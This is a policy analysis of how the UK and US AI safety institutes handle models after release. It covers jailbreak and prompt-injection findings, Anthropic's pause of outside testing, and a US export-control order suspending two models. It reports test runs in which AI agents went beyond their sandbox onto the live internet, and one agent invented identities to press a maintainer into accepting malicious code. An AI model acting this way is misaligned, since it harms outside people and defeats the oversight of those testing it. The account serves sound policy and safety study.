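The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that set up UK AISI, says the institute "is not a regulator" and "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". The institute calls itself "a research organisation" on the web page carrying its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

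The 2023 paper also rules out results that could automatically trigger a restriction. The institute won't declare any system "safe", and its evaluations are not a "pass/fail test". A developer that hears from UK AISI about a worrying result has no published standard to check it against, so the two sides would have to argue about how serious it is while the model remained in use.

One passage in the paper comes close to describing restriction requests. The government wrote that it was "developing processes" for companies to respond to the institute's findings, "taking action where governments identify potential risks". The passage isn't limited to unreleased models. Governments would identify risks and companies would act on them, which is roughly how a restriction request would work. But the government was describing a plan, and the five memoranda discussed here contain no such process. The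 institute's unpublished agreements might contain one, though a developer would probably have asked for more precise wording than "potential risks".

The paper also describes evaluations of AI's effects on society, which would take place partly after deployment and draw on "usage data and incident reporting". The government suggested that the institute could also support a process for academics and the public to report harms and vulnerabilities in deployed systems. Both would help officials judge whether a flaw was hurting people. The institute was also to share its results, where appropriate, with other countries in which a model would be deployed, some of which may have powers over products that UK AISI lacks.

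It's unclear how much of this still holds, since a Conservative government published the paper and lost office the next year. The basic position seems not to have changed, though. According to the same government answer that mentions mitigations, the UK believes that regulators should deal with the "vast majority" of AI systems "at the point of use". Under that approach, for example, a health regulator might act against a hospital's diagnostic tool, but it's much less clear which regulator, if any, would act against the general-purpose model the tool is built on.

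In August 2026, after AI agents had crossed boundaries during cybersecurity evaluations, Narayan defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The law under discussion concerned testing before release, so unless Parliament added provisions on models in service, UK AISI would still lack power over them.

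In October Narayan announced that UK AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the digital and culture ministry would "develop robust ways" to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* adds that the government also planned amendments to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on reporting and reviewing serious incidents. Containing an agent that has broken into a company's network might well mean asking its developer to cut off the underlying model. The three bodies would then need to settle who contacts the developer, and this may be the first British process for making such a request.

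Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British AI policy research organization, said the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She added that a duty to report incidents was only under consideration, and that it might fall on the operators of essential services that suffer an attack rather than on AI companies. In that case, a hospital would have to report that an AI agent had disabled its systems, but the developer of the model running the agent would not.

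Burnham asked for more but proposed no greater powers. In a statement on November 30, 2026, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he called for an international agreement under which people could tell when AI "is going wrong and step in", and developers would report incidents quickly. He promised that UK AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. For now, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models, though they can decline it.

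## What have the institutes done with access after release?

The institutes have used their access to find weaknesses in products already in use, and developers have fixed them, in one case within a business day. No developer is publicly known to have withdrawn a model because an institute found a problem with it. Few cases are known, though, and most of the detail comes from the developers.

### The fixes of 2025

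On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the US institute and UK AISI. The clearest case in either account involves ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched that July to carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped the US institute's team understand how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was working on and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

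The team first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then got past those protections by adding a hijacking attack, in which an outsider tricks an agent into following the wrong instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. The institute reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The kind of flaw probably explains much of that speed. The institute could demonstrate a working attack, so there was little to dispute, and customers presumably lost nothing from the repair. Software companies routinely fix flaws like these when outside researchers report them.

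From May 2025, UK AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful questions. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and whenever OpenAI strengthened a safeguard, UK AISI attacked it again.

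The work continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI decided how to respond to each one. It changed the product in some cases, corrected its policy enforcement in others, and for some reports gave extra training to its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous content. OpenAI doesn't specify how many reports arrived after a launch or how long the fixes took, so the ChatGPT Agent flaws are the only ones in its account that testers definitely found in a released product.

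Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks. Both institutes attacked several versions, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses "both before and after deployment". Some attacks hid misleading instructions in the text, and Anthropic patched the weaknesses they exposed. Others disguised harmful requests so that the filters didn't recognize them. After one such jailbreak, the company rebuilt the structure of its safeguards, because blocking that attack alone would have left similar ones open. Anthropic doesn't say how long the repairs took or which weaknesses the testers found after release.

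In both accounts the developer chose the remedy, and neither company mentions an institute setting a deadline or insisting on a particular fix. Anthropic may not have needed such a demand, since daily contact with the testers during critical phases would already have put some pressure on its engineers to solve problems.

A tighter filter may also block legitimate questions from people such as virus researchers. Neither company discusses this drawback, and customers seem to have either accepted it or not noticed it.

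The evidence for these fixes is good but one-sided. NIST and UK AISI both referred readers to the companies' posts for the details, which suggests they didn't dispute them. OpenAI also reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one. But a developer is unlikely to write publicly about a weakness it decided not to fix, so we can't tell from the two accounts how often developers make that choice.

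### UK AISI's runs of July 2026

UK AISI's most alarming published result was about how models behaved, which is harder to fix than a filter. On July 28, 2026, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving its research systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the traffic to a test in which AI agents had to break into a simulated computer network. The institute had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

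One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that UK AISI hadn't authorized. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

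| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The table suggests that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs, but the runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. The test also encouraged this behavior. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't finish the task without leaving the simulated network, and no prompt explained how it could use the internet. But in other runs, agents went out of bounds even though they had everything they needed to finish the task properly.

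UK AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It also cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models, which is the only immediate restriction on a model that anyone announced.

Before going public on August 4, UK AISI notified GitHub, which confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. The two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to warn the users the agents had contacted. UK AISI also contacted other affected parties, which it did not name, and planned an outside review by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. UK AISI doesn't mention informing the US institute or any regulator.

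OpenAI learned of the incident on August 3, six days after UK AISI detected it, according to OpenAI (2026). Anthropic hasn't said when it learned. The delay is understandable, because UK AISI spent days searching the runs and only one of the ten involved OpenAI's model. But the US institute had reported the ChatGPT Agent flaws at once, and six days would be a long time if customers had been using the same version of the model.

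UK AISI stressed that neither model was commercially available in the configuration it had tested. But Anthropic provides Mythos 5 to selected partners, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that this model "likewise runs without cyber safeguards". Those partners may therefore have had something close to the version that misbehaved.

Neither developer announced a limit on its model in response. OpenAI announced no change for customers using GPT-5.6 Sol, but promised to review how it handles outside tests, including requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, and to set clearer rules for reporting incidents. Anthropic called for a broader conversation about testing AI agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By the end of August it was also preparing safety practices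 for partners that use Mythos 5. These practices come closest to a restriction following an institute's test, but they would govern how partners use the model, not their access to it. Anthropic was also responding to incidents in its own tests.

### Anthropic's halt of outside testing

Anthropic had discovered those incidents a few days before UK AISI's alert. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company then began reviewing its own records on July 23 and "stopped all cyber evaluations the same day". The review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations during tests involving Irregular,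 a private evaluation company.

UK AISI started its test two days later and included Mythos 5, so "all" can't have covered every test by a government institute unless UK AISI ignored the halt, which nobody has suggested. Anthropic's August 31 post describes a narrower pause, in external cyber evaluations "of pre-release models". Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) and Reuters describe it the same way, and Reuters adds that it lasted several weeks. A pause limited in this way would have let tests of a model already available to partners continue.

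It's harder to establish whether the halt stopped institutes from testing unreleased models. Anthropic neither names nor exempts them. Read literally, the halt includes government institutes because they are external to the company. The conditions for resuming also include them, since Anthropic asked "every organization that tests pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards" to accept those conditions. But the company could have made a private exception, and neither institute appears to have said publicly that it lost access.

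Under the new conditions, cyber tests should run without internet access by default. Before starting, testers should have the model try to break out of the test environment and confirm that the task can be solved. Each prompt should state what the model may and may not do, and a monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds. A tester that wants internet access for an unreleased model must work with Anthropic to determine whether it can reliably detect and stop misbehavior.

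UK AISI's July test wouldn't have met several of these conditions. The institute may well have welcomed them, since it had already announced similar changes. The conditions still give the developer a say in which experiments a government may run. Anthropic had good safety reasons in this case, but a developer could use the same power to avoid an unwelcome test.

The conditions don't apply to customers using models with safeguards in place, such as Claude Fable 5. During a halt, an institute could therefore still test the public version of a model as a customer, if the developer's terms allowed it, but it would lose access to versions with reduced safeguards. A halt is most likely just after an incident, when officials would most want information from testing those versions.

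A developer can also withhold a single model from pre-release testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, which therefore missed the period when safeguards can still change before launch. The institute can test such a model only after release, when any weakness it finds is already in the version customers use.

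Anthropic has been more open about the terms of METR's investigation into Anthropic's own incidents. It says the agreement runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and lets METR see test transcripts and speak to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. A developer can evidently publish the main terms of an outside investigation without revealing secrets.

### The limits on the US institute's publications

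Limits on what an institute may publish also affect what the public learns about a released model. Amrith Ramkumar's "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow", published in The Wall Street Journal on June 9, 2026, was the first report that the White House had restricted the US institute. It relied on unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the report as saying that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the president's June 2 executive order. Ramkumar's sources expected the institute to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

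The reported reason was a growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a fair reason to withhold the details of a jailbreak, but a weaker one to withhold the fact that an institute found it and the developer fixed it. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published that kind of information the year before.

Other accounts support the Journal's. In a letter of June 26, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd 2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reported that the administration had stopped the institute's model assessments from appearing in June. The stop was still in place in November, according to Associated Press. Transformer added that in May the Commerce Department had removed,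 without explanation, a section of its website on the testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

The stop applies to the institute's own findings about particular models. The institute can evidently still publish its methods, and a partner can publish results. On October 28, Scale AI published a 600-question chemistry benchmark that it had developed with the institute, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they mostly answered questions even when they recognized that the answers could be used for harm. A month later, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asked for public comment on the institute's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't.

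Those reports mattered most for open models, which nobody can withdraw, because warning users is one of the few useful things an institute can do about them. Budd's letter cites the institute's evaluations of DeepSeek's open models, which found significant security weaknesses. Budd argued that the reports helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese systems. It isn't clear that the White House meant to stop those reports too.

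Without public reports on American models, it is harder to check what developers do after a test, and customers have to rely on the company's account of what the institute found and whether the fix worked. Developers could also lack information. According to Budd, the executive order lets the director of the NSA decide when to share the government's classified cyber assessments with developers. If officials were as cautious with the institute's findings, a developer might not hear about a flaw in time to fix it.

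### Why there have been no withdrawals

The institutes have had limited reason to ask developers to withdraw a model. The flaws of 2025 were fixable, and the developers wanted to fix them. The agents' behavior in July 2026 was much more serious, but it occurred with safeguards switched off, and both developers could point out that the public used a different configuration.

After the July incidents, Anthropic recreated one of its own incidents in a simulation, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 were willing to about 30% of the time. Anthropic searched the model's training for the cause of its biased reasoning but found no single cause, so there was no obvious flaw to fix. The company considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack, and it found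 that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. That is a reasonable defense of Fable 5, but it is less convincing for partners that use Mythos 5 without those classifiers, since some may use it for security work that resembles the tests.

Anthropic announced no plan to withdraw Mythos 5 from those partners. There is also no sign that UK AISI asked it to, though the institute might not have disclosed such a request. When these findings came out, Anthropic hadn't yet assessed the transcripts from UK AISI's own incident.

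The two Anthropic models that left service in June 2026 did so because of a government order. The US institute seems to have tested the model days earlier, but according to Transformer, its evaluations had little influence on the decision.

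## What happened when the US government wanted a released model restricted?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time government intervention led to the suspension of general access to a model. The order lasted 18 days.

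### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 with what it called the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for organizations that use the model to defend computer systems.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), testers from the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and Anthropic spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The company reported that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. On the day of the release, Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, wrote on X that he and a colleague had needed only a few hours to make Fable 5 give malicious answers to single questions. After two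 more days of work, their jailbreak sometimes let the model carry out several malicious steps with software tools, according to The Stack. Davies described this as substantial progress toward a universal jailbreak.

It's unclear what US officials thought of the release. A person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the administration had earlier tried and failed to stop the release, according to an Axios report cited in the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Officials may have disagreed with each other, since no law gave any agency the job of approving models. Anthropic could also have mistaken a tester's lack of objections for permission.

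The finding that set off the order came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and resells its models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. Security teams use such code, called a proof of concept, to understand and fix flaws, but attackers can learn from it too. Amazon reportedly took its findings to Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to US officials, reportedly about the abilities of frontier models in general, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

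David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, said that officials then warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. If he is right, the government asked for a restriction first and issued an order when Anthropic refused. Anthropic had little time to consider the request. Reuters' report implies that the government first contacted the company on June 12, the day of the order, and a member of the House of Lords said that Trump had given it less than 90 minutes, according to Parallel Parliament.

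Anthropic received the order at 5:21pm Eastern Time in a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick, and it took effect immediately. That evening, one customer, Willison (2026), ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model replied just before 9:58pm, but the next attempt failed at 9:59pm, a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. The error message recommended Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model that Anthropic kept running.

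Commerce had written to Anthropic, so the companies that resell the models heard from Anthropic. According to The State of AI, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, posted a short notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users of Bedrock, its service for running AI models. The models also disappeared from Microsoft's services. There seems to be no public account of how Google's cloud customers learned of the change. Some businesses may not have known that they were using Fable 5, because their software switched to the newest model automatically or a supplier had built it into a product. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to check for such hidden connections and to ask whether any supplier was still sending requests to the suspended models.

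### The legal basis

Export controls are laws that limit sending goods, software and technical knowledge abroad, mostly for security reasons. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main system, under the Export Administration Regulations. A company usually checks these rules to find out whether it needs a license to send a product to a particular country. But BIS can also impose a license requirement on a company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment that a new rule normally requires. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

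Lutnick's letter was of this type. It required a license for any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Although this was formally a license requirement and not a ban, in practice Anthropic had to stop foreign access until it had a license or Commerce changed its mind. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance, according to Reuters.

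Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the models' reported hacking abilities gave that concern a factual basis, but that requiring a license on these grounds for every foreign person was unprecedented. Commerce may have wanted worldwide coverage because a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account from anywhere.

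The order covered foreign nationals inside the US through a rule on "deemed exports", which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the US as exporting it to their home country. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule, but people on temporary work visas generally are. A Canadian engineer working for Anthropic in San Francisco on such a visa would therefore have lost access, while a Canadian colleague with a green card could have kept it. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control of this kind could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

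The order's legal basis is doubtful. A user of Fable 5 sends text over the internet and gets text back, but never receives the model. According to Mayer Brown, BIS had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

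The government could have replied that access to a model amounts to a transfer, because a foreign developer can train its own system on the model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, since the deemed export rule doesn't cover compiled software, even though people can reverse engineer it with enough effort. Rozenshtein suggested another argument, that a model's answers could count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. That could justify blocking some answers, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole.

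Commerce usually has the State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no such review had taken place before the Anthropic letter and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026). Four members of Congress from both parties had already asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act (US House of Representatives, 2026).

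On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left the court little to block, so the courts may not settle whether such an order is legal until the government issues another one.

### The government's case

Officials don't appear to have published their evidence. Their case comes from Lutnick's letter, Sacks' posts and Kessler's testimony.

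According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the warning came from a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government. Sacks claimed that the jailbreak was serious enough to make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic put keeping its consumer product on sale ahead of safety. He wrote that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and was surprised that a company known for its concern with safety would refuse a reasonable request to fix a jailbreak (Reece, 2026).

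Anthropic's own descriptions of the model support this argument. In its June 30 post, it said Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The public had a version of the same model, and only the safeguards blocked those abilities. An official who heard within days of the release that a respected company had got past the safeguards had reason to worry, even if the researchers hadn't produced anything dangerous. UK AISI's early results also support the argument, though The Stack could not establish whether they influenced the order.

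The US had also expressed concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). If this concern was part of the reason for the order, it would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users didn't need a jailbreak. It would also fit the rule on military intelligence better than Amazon's finding does.

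Kessler told the committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the risk of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" with Amazon's chief executive. That evaluation would be the most useful evidence in the dispute, but neither Kessler nor Lutnick described what was in it.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised the order and presented it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. His support hurt the government's technical argument by strengthening the suspicion that officials were punishing a company they disliked. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. Reece, who quoted him, thought the mistrust between the two sides must have had some influence.

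### The case against the order

Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. The company said the jailbreak involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that this had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

By June 30 Anthropic had tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the proof of concept. If these results are right, suspending Fable 5 kept nobody from getting this help. The results are Anthropic's own, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also reported that the abilities in the Amazon report were, "by all accounts", not cutting-edge.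 Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, read a copy of Amazon's findings and said the prompts were meant to support defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

Anthropic's account shifted a little. Its first statement mentioned flaws that the model had found but no code for exploiting them. In its June 30 post, Anthropic included the proof of concept and called the behavior a "borderline case" for Fable 5's safeguards. This modest concession makes Amazon's decision to report the finding easier to understand.

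Anthropic and the administration roughly agree about what Fable 5 did for the Amazon researchers but disagree about what it proved. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by the help it gave, which was unremarkable. The administration seems to have taken it as a sign that someone else might get more past the safeguards. An independent team could test that by trying the same technique on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, but no outside tester appears to have published a result.

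More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. AI Village, a group that organizes public events where people attack AI systems, helped write it. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) accepts that determined attackers can get past a model's guardrails, but says this is true of every model, so a standard of perfect resistance would be impossible to apply consistently. It also argues that the order harmed security, because attackers exploit newly reported flaws ever faster and independent developers, many of them not US citizens, increasingly depend on AI to repair their code in time. This second argument is weaker for Fable 5, because the model's strict filters already blocked much routine security work and Opus 4.8 was still available.

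Other critics objected mainly to the process. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, said on LinkedIn that the case showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He pointed out that the bureau that had stopped Fable 5 was allowing advanced AI chip exports to China in exchange for a share of the revenue. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and says it undercuts global safety.

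Days before the order, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment showed it to be unacceptably risky. Anthropic repeated the point on June 12 and asked for a process set out in law. Rozenshtein similarly argued that Congress would have to set standards if the government wanted to switch models on and off. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* interprets the order as a disputed safety measure carried out with the wrong tool, and suggests that it singled out foreigners only because export law was the quickest tool available.

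In the August letter (US Senate, 2026), five Democratic senators asked what notice a company gets, how it can submit technical evidence or appeal, and how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a fixable flaw or an unacceptable ability. They also asked about model changes that officials request informally while raising the possibility of export controls. They had good reason to ask, because Kessler had told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had tools to use if they ignored the voluntary testing framework in the June 2 executive order.

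### How access came back

Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily after the order, and its technical staff visited the Commerce Department on June 15. The first result came on June 26, when Lutnick wrote that Commerce would no longer require a license for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

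The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, while the public version stayed offline. This makes sense if the government cared most about who was using the model. Commerce could check a list of 100 institutions but not hundreds of millions of people, so Fable 5 had to wait for better safeguards.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that any answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Days after Fable 5 returned, users complained that it was more restrictive than before, including on basic biology questions, and Anthropic promised to reduce the errors.

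On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the risks "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). He also wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" is an unusual word for an export official to use, since export rules control where a product goes. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day, and customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft got it back soon after.

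The settlement left three things unexplained. The order had been about foreign users, but neither side announced any check on users' nationality, which supports the view that the government wanted the jailbreak fixed and used the law available to it. Commerce didn't publish the standard that the new safeguards had met. Mythos 5 also stayed restricted after the legal controls had ended. Anthropic said on June 30 that it was still coordinating with the government about giving the model to more partners at home and abroad, though by then this coordination was voluntary, at least formally.

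The company also promised the government earlier and deeper access to future models. Only the negotiators know how much that promise mattered compared with the new classifier.

### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Part of the problem in June was that officials and Anthropic had no shared way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic says it is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft is based on how the company's classifiers work, which is to deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in that margin, a narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behavior, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic rated every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 as minor.

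The draft scale scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | When the score is high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the user gets beyond existing tools, including weaker models | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack the same technique works for | It works for many targets or methods |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | It works on the first or second try |
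| Discoverability | How easily someone can get hold of the technique | It is already widely known online |

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low for capability gain and breadth. It might score higher for ease, because asking a model to read code and fix the flaws takes little skill. It would have scored low for discoverability while only a few people had the report. Anthropic's June post didn't explain how to combine the four scores, so an official couldn't yet have used the scale to decide whether to act.

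The first criterion would cause arguments because it compares a jailbroken model with whatever else is available. The same jailbreak would score lower each time a rival released a stronger model, even though it helped an attacker just as much. The scale also grades what a technique can do today. UK AISI's unfinished jailbreak might have scored modestly in June based on its results at that point, although the more worrying fact was how quickly two people had produced it.

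Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how fast it responds to jailbreaks. For the most severe, such as one that criminals are using to cripple power grids or banks, it will start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock and a program through which researchers can submit them. The developer still does the scoring, so an official who disagreed about a jailbreak would have clearer terms for arguing the case but no more say in the outcome.

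### What the two institutes did

A company found the jailbreak, and the Commerce Department acted on it through export law. In public accounts, the US institute's only definite role came near the end, when its researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The institute hasn't published its own findings, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting favorable ones. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the institute thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted the order, which is awkward for the government.

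Kessler described a larger role for the institute. When a committee member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessing the risk was the institute's job. That could mean the institute's scientists had advised Lutnick before June 12, but that reading conflicts with Transformer's report that their evaluations had little influence. Kessler may only have been describing which office normally does such work.

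There is also no sign that officials used the institute's agreement with Anthropic to raise the problem. The institute could probably have reproduced Amazon's result within days and compared it with what other models could do, as Anthropic later did. Officials who believed they faced a working cyberweapon may have felt they couldn't wait, though the institute's report of flaws in ChatGPT Agent had led to a quick fix in 2025. In that case OpenAI had agreed that the flaws were a problem, while Anthropic didn't agree in June that there was one.

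UK AISI almost certainly lost access to both models, although neither it nor Anthropic seems to have confirmed this. Anthropic had switched the models off for all users. Even a separate copy for testing would have needed a license, since the order covered foreign organizations as well as individuals, and the June 26 exemption was for US institutions. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organization, said on June 15 that UK AISI couldn't help Anthropic fix the vulnerabilities while the ban lasted. The next day, a British minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been among a handful of organizations with access to both models before their release, but this doesn't establish what access it had by June 16.

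So the order cut off the team that had made the most progress against Fable 5's safeguards while Anthropic was rebuilding them. UK AISI had Mythos 5 again by July 25, when it began the test in which agents escaped onto the live internet. When Anthropic later withheld Mythos 5.1, British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic hadn't explained that decision, and a connection with the June order is plausible but unproven.

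## Do the other US commitments of 2026 cover models after release?

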